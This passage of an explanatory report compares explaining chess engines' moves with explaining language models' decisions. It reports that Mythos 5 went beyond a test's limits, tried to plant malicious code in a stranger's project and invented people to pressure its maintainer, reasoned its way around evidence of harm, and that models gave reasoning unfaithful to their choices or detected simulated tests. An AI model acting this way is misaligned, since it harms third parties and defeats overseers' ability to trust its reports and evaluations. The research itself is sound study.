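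The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on the training. The company took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of exercises that teach proper limits, some of which reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the midway copy's reasoning averaged 5.2 before this extra training and about 2.8 after it, while the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

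Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Including the exercises would probably have reduced the behaviour, but that does not explain where it came from, and the higher score at the halfway point suggests that it was already there.

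### Has anyone else checked?

Anthropic was studying its own models and had an obvious interest in the answer. It chose the questions, designed the graders and decided what to publish. In its favour, the September verdict is harsher than the July one, and the company released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could examine it. It also admits that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, including what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

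METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, with access to further transcripts and the company's staff. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its earlier inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concerned OpenAI's agents.

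In a separate case in July, Mythos 5 also acted against real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

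For the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed that run from the summary of the model's earlier work, with all outside systems now simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

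The model's answer to a direct question was therefore a very poor guide to what it would do. The institute's findings are more troubling than Anthropic's in one respect, because in Anthropic's experiment a flat statement that the target was real had been enough to stop Mythos 5 from using its original route. The difference may come from where the evidence appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model had seen, while the institute put its facts in a summary of past work, and in Anthropic's own test the effect of reminders faded quickly.

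Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for the maintainer being fake. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep one in their projects. All the bad arguments they observed favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on, and Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did. They conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaged in motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a model needs affects how it interprets the evidence. Anthropic agrees, but they too relied heavily on reasoning text and answers to questions, and they had no access to details of the training.

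Other models also attacked after saying that it would do harm. Six of the seven models the researchers compared showed a clear mismatch between answer and action when asked whether a real person would be harmed, but only three did when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

They left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it so often suspected that its surroundings were simulated. In a broader set of simulated tests, Astra's reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs. Re-running a decision with edited evidence can explain the original only if the model treats both situations the same way, which it may not do if it can tell them apart.

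## Why is a language model's decision harder to reconstruct than a move?

The position a chess network receives is the same in a tournament and in a laboratory, so the network cannot distinguish an analyst's rerun from the original game. Games also make an analyst's work easier in other ways, some of which help to justify a move and others to find its cause.

| | Go or chess | Language model | What the difference makes harder |
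|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Win, draw or loss | Often none that everyone accepts | Mainly justification |
| Situation | The whole position is on the board | The text describes a world outside it | Justification, and experiments on the cause |
| Alternatives | About 30 legal moves in chess | Practically unlimited text | Mainly causal explanation |
| Record | Visit counts that determine the move | Reasoning text that may not determine the answer | Causal explanation |

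### What a game provides

A win in Go means the same to everyone, so a program's estimates, though uncertain, refer to something definite. *How to Make AlphaGo’s Children Explainable*, a philosophical article, quotes the Go researchers Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, who point out that a perfect player would rate every position at 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so any other number reflects ignorance. An analyst can reduce that ignorance by having programs play on from the position a thousand times.

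A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Even if it did, the bank, the applicant and a regulator might still disagree about whether it should have refused. The unknown outcome and the lack of an agreed standard mainly make it harder to tell whether a decision was justified. They also make its causes somewhat harder to find, because an analyst who knows exactly what training rewarded has a better idea of what to look for in the network.

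A chess position is also easy to describe completely. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives its network the position in 77 characters, which mainly leave out the history of the game. That history matters because a position that occurs three times is a draw. An analyst can print every token of a language model's input too. But when the input is a loan applicant's letter, whether the bank should refuse her may depend on facts that the letter omits or gets wrong.

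This matters less for causal explanation, because the analyst has everything the model received. The difficulty is in changing that input, which is harder with a text than with a board position. If the analyst removes a letter's paragraph on missed payments, the letter may contradict itself further down, or look so odd that the model responds as if it were a test.

An analyst can compare a chess move with all its alternatives by having an engine evaluate every legal move and reading off the probability that the network gave to each. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10¹⁰⁰ different answers of 20 tokens. Most would be gibberish, and the bank only has to show that its decision was reasonable, not that its letter was the best possible. But an analyst who asks why the model refused the loan instead of granting it still has to find the many ways of writing a refusal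 and add up their probabilities. Researchers often avoid this by making the model choose between a few options, but it may decide differently when it writes freely.

A game-playing system's search record helps explain only what caused a move. A language model's answer need not follow from its chain of thought, and chess is a good place to see how much the two can differ.

### Ideas without names

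Language models have some advantages that AlphaZero lacks. They learned from human writing, so people already have words for much of what they represent. When Claude worked out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the Jacobian lens showed the word "spider", which anyone could understand without studying the model. Users can also ask a language model for its reasons, and even an unfaithful chain of thought can suggest an experiment.

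Been Kim argues that game programs may use ideas for which people have no words. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim pictures two overlapping circles, M for what machines represent and H for what humans represent. Kim compares the part of M outside H to the Korean word *jeong*, a feeling between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. A foreigner would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand the word properly. Kim puts move 37 in this part of M. People may be able to follow the move in retrospect, with pages of detail, but they don't know how to generalise it. Kim also expects machines' surprising behaviour to come from there.

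Kim thinks researchers spent years pretending that M and H were the same. Kim's example is a method that highlights the pixels that supposedly influenced an image classifier. In 2018, Kim and others replaced a trained network's settings with random ones. This made its predictions meaningless, but the highlighting looked almost the same. During the talk, Kim swapped the two pictures and said that nobody had noticed. The result is strong evidence against the highlighting but weak evidence for Kim's larger point, because a method that gives the same picture for a random network would be just as useless if the trained network contained only ideas that people know.

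The study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero is better evidence, though it also suggests that many of these ideas are less foreign than the picture implies. Schut and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of superhuman play: more computation, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They found that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break with the usual principles. In one position, most players would continue their attack by capturing on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. The plan has no name, but it can be described in a sentence, as *jeong* can, though that description leaves out when to use the plan.

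Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe a similar limit in Go. The sequence of moves a program expects helps a player most when the player could have had the idea but missed an important later move. More often, they write, the program relies on a judgement of the whole board that is difficult to explain in human terms.

Language models probably have fewer nameless ideas about their subject matter than game-playing systems do, because people wrote the texts they learned from. But that doesn't mean they process those ideas as people do. Claude, for example, did not add 36 and 59 in the way it said it had. A language model can also give a false reason for its decision, which the chess engine Leela can't do because it doesn't explain its moves.

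Kim's proposed remedy, teaching people what machines know, also works best in a game. Kim raises several doubts about it, asking how we would know that a machine is better than us, which experts we should teach, and how we would check that they had learned anything. Chess has ratings to compare players, recognised champions to teach, and puzzles with answers to test them. Good doctors disagree with one another, so a study of four doctors would be much harder to score.

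### Strong chess without a search

The comparison so far has mixed differences in the kind of system with differences in the kind of task. Looking at a system that resembles a language model but plays chess helps separate them.

Ruoss and colleagues built one at Google DeepMind. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the player's chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. Then they trained a transformer with 270 million settings to predict these estimates. The network receives a position and one legal move, and assigns a probability to each of 128 ranges of winning chance. The program repeats this for each legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

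In fast games against people on Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero did with search. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the solutions.

An analyst of one of the program's moves has about 30 numbers, one for each legal move. They explain little about the choice except that the program always plays the move with the highest number. There are no lines of play or replies to examine, because the program considered none. To learn why one move got 71 per cent and another 64, the analyst has to study the activations, as with a language model. This is a little easier for the chess program, which runs its network once for each legal move, than for a language model, which runs again for every token of a long answer. But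 even for one pass of a chess network, Lin and colleagues could explain only part of a single move.

Justifying the move is no harder than before. Anyone can have Stockfish search the same position and check whether the move is sound. For example, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) shows a position where the team's network finds the only move that saves the game and correctly rates the result as a draw. The move sets up a fortress, an arrangement that the stronger side cannot break into. A chess teacher could quickly explain why the move works, and the explanation would be right whether or not anything in the network corresponds to a fortress.

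Without the search, then, the analyst loses much of the causal explanation but keeps almost all of the justification. Conversely, suppose a bank's program searched through thousands of simulated futures for each applicant and saved every visit count. The bank's engineers could explain why the program refused someone about as well as an analyst can explain one of AlphaGo's moves, but the bank might still have no idea whether the refusal was right.

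### Checking a language model's account of its own moves

When a language model plays chess and explains its moves, researchers can check the explanation against a chess engine. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kyuyoung Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each with 8 billion parameters, to analyse chess positions in a fixed form. For each of three candidate moves, the model wrote down what the move captures, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. Then it named the best move. A simple program extracted each claim and compared it with the analysis from Stockfish, a chess engine.

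At first the models played badly, but they nearly always chose the move their own analysis rated highest. The researchers then trained them further with reinforcement learning. They rewarded one version essentially for the quality of its move, and another also for correct claims in its analysis.

| Training | Qwen: best move found | Qwen: move agrees with its analysis | Llama: best move found | Llama: move agrees with its analysis |
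|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| Then rewards for the move | 53.4% | 72.1% | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| Then rewards for the move and the claims | 53.6% | 97.8% | 54.5% | 98.5% |

After training on moves alone, the Llama model played much better, but in more than two thirds of positions it chose a move that its own analysis did not rate highest. This could not happen in AlphaGo's search, where the figures determine the move. Something other than the written comparison made the Llama model choose well. The same pattern appeared when Kyuyoung Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 44.6 to 76.0 per cent, while the share of answers that matched the conclusion of its own working fell from 82.1 to 62.1 per cent.

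Rewarding the claims restored the agreement without weakening the model's play. The analysis also became more accurate, which makes it a better justification for the move, but it may still not be what caused the model to choose it. A model that has already chosen a move could learn to fill in figures that are roughly right and consistent with its choice. Researchers could test this by changing a winning chance in the text from 87 to 40 per cent and seeing whether the model still recommends the move.

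What a model learns before it learns to reason also seems to affect whether its reasoning matches its decision. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to name the best move at once and another to write out the best line of four to six moves, counting each side's moves separately, with an evaluation at the end. After further training by reward, both played about equally well, but the copy that had learned to name moves directly often gave a good move that had little to do with the reasoning before it. The researchers suggest that it may be rationalising a move it has "already decided". They had another language model judge whether the reasoning and move agreed, which can expose an unfaithful explanation, though an explanation that passes may still be unfaithful.

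An explanation can also agree with a model's choice while conveying little about it beyond the choice itself. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, found this by removing the moves from explanations and asking other models to guess them. The explanations came from GPT-4.1 mini, an older and very weak player that suggested legal moves only about half the time. With the full explanation of an endgame puzzle, a Llama model identified GPT's move in 68.0 per cent of cases. This fell to 7.3 per cent with the moves blanked out, hardly better than the 4.7 per cent it got from the position alone.

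Mentioning a familiar theme didn't help much either. In pawn endings, GPT's explanations often mentioned an expected theme, such as promoting a pawn. When they did, a reader could guess the move more often, but the move was correct only 14.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent without the theme. A chess student would probably find such an explanation more convincing without good reason. Parfenova also gave a Qwen model short explanations that belonged to other puzzles. The correct move then ranked among its top three 26 per cent of the time, down from 42 per cent, so irrelevant text can influence a choice.

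Much stronger players make better explainers, but the same question applies to them. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system that connects a small language model to a Leela network so that the model can use Leela's activations while it writes. To explain a position, QUEEN first explains the positions that follow its three most promising moves. Another language model merges these explanations into one, and the researchers train QUEEN to write the merged version directly. Seven rounds of this training raised QUEEN's estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster and far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071.

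On 1,000 positions from ordinary games, QUEEN recommended a sound move 97.1 per cent of the time, but the whole line it gave in support was free of mistakes only 66.6 per cent of the time. In about three positions out of ten, therefore, it backed a sound move with a faulty line, which a player who checked only the move would miss. Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same in about a quarter of positions.

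To test whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's preferred move and attaches an explanation afterwards, Bhaskar and colleagues picked 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8 per cent of them. This rules out plain copying, but QUEEN may still choose its own move without reasoning in words and explain it afterwards. In the example they print, the text names the best move before giving the reasons for it, so those written reasons can't have produced the move.

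QUEEN also gives some support to Been Kim's argument. It plays worse than the Leela network it draws on, which Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of expressing expert knowledge in language. A GPT judge scored its use of chess concepts at only 2.76 out of 5. The researchers say this is because training of this kind can't teach QUEEN to describe patterns it has never seen described.

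### Proofs found by AI

A language model's output can sometimes be easier to justify than any chess move. In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing that had been open since the late 2000s. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) reports that the company's research system found the proof using an Anthropic model that is not public.

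The conjecture concerns polynomials that take n bits, each 0 or 1, and give a number between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has degree d and its values vary by more than a trivial amount, then at least one bit must have an influence of at least

1 / (some fixed polynomial in d)

The influence of a bit is roughly how much the result changes on average when that bit flips. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why the theorem matters. For yes-or-no questions about random bits, it rules out quantum computers that need vastly fewer looks at the input than ordinary ones. It does not affect speedups for problems with special structure, such as factoring large numbers.

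The proof is correct because it passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step, but people need longer to understand it. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), independent review was continuing in early November, and four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were studying the proof and preparing a shorter version for other mathematicians. They can do this without knowing how the model found the proof. Human proofs are held to the same standard. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about a person's attempted proof that turned out to contain an error.

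Something similar happened with 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had widely assumed that this takes about n² steps for n numbers. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that about n^1.9992 steps are enough. An internal Anthropic model had produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened. Their version explains better why the theorem is true, but it is further from whatever happened inside the model.

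A Lean certificate alone would not have given them this. Like an endgame tablebase, it guarantees the result without revealing the main idea. But mathematicians can try to group, shorten and name the steps of a proof, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did. If they could not do this with a very long proof, its readers would have a guaranteed result without the main idea, as Berliner and Day did with the tablebase.

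How the model produced a proof still matters for some questions, such as whether it took its central idea from an obscure paper or whether it is likely to solve the next problem. Reading the proof won't answer these questions, but nobody has to answer them before using the theorem, because the proof can be checked line by line. A patient can't check medical advice from the same kind of model that way, because the advice depends on facts about the patient's body that aren't in the text and on how much risk the patient is willing to take.

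### Assuming that the program plays to win

People predicted chess computers' moves long before anyone could read a network's activations. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to do it. The first two work from the physics of the machine and from the design of its program. The third is to treat the computer as a player that knows the position and wants to win, look for the best move, and expect the computer to play it. Dennett argues that only the third is practical for a strong program, and that it works whether or not the computer really wants anything.

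Explaining a move by why it is good works because the rules of a game set the aim and the options, and the board supplies the information. The player only has to find the best move. A reason why a move is good is therefore also a reason to expect a strong program to play it, so commentators can often present a move's justification as if it were its cause without going wrong.

Knowing the goal helps people even when the rest of an explanation is poor. AIhub describes an experiment by Been Kim and colleagues in which people played a cooking game with advice from a machine. Some advice came with a goal, such as "chop tomatoes for the pasta sauce", and some did not. When the researchers made the advice unreliable, the players who knew the goal coped better.

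The assumption has limits even in games. We can use it to predict that a strong program's move will be good, but not which move it will be, so it could not have helped the commentators in Seoul predict move 37. It also fails when the program's aim differs slightly from winning, as Ruoss and colleagues saw in their chess transformer. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but they had recorded every such position as a 100 per cent chance of winning, however long the mate would take. In an overwhelmingly winning position, the network therefore rates several moves as equally good. It also has no memory of its earlier moves, so it may start on one winning plan and then switch to another.

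In one game the program could have forced mate in three moves with a knight check on h6, but it gave a different check that led to mate in five. Choosing a slower mate like this occasionally lets an opponent draw or even win. It may also partly explain why the program was rated 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs, since people tend to resign hopeless positions while programs play on.

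The network behaves this way because it picks the move with the highest recorded chance of winning, and nothing in the records favours winning soon. This behaviour would baffle anyone who assumed that the network plays to win, but Ruoss and colleagues could correct that assumption because they had written the training targets themselves. To fix the problem, they had Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all five looked almost certain to win.

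A language model's aim is much harder to infer from its training. It learned first to predict text and then to produce answers that people or automatic graders reward. It might have learned to give the answer that is true, the one the user would like, or the one a grader would accept. For most questions these answers are the same, so we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is trying to help. But they differ in some of the cases where people most want an explanation.

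Suppose the bank's officer writes "I have my doubts about this one" on a loan application, and the model recommends refusal. The model may have been weighing the applicant's debts or agreeing with the officer. Both would lead to the same recommendation, and the model could write the same sensible paragraph about debt in either case.

Uncertainty about a model's aim also makes it harder to infer what the model believed. When a chess program leaves its queen where the opponent can take it, we conclude that it missed something or has seen further than we have, because we know it is trying to win. A language model that does something harmful could have had a good aim and a false belief, or a careless aim and a true belief. Anthropic first assumed that its models had a good aim when they carried out the break-ins, and so concluded that they had acted on a false belief. It later had to withdraw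 that conclusion.

Analysts can sometimes test whether the model's stated reason is the real one by changing one thing at a time. For the loan, they could delete the officer's remark and run the application again, then restore the remark and remove the debts. If the model refuses the loan whenever the remark is there and grants it whenever the remark is gone, the debts it cited were not the reason. A chess analyst rarely needs such an experiment, because everyone knows what the program was built to do.
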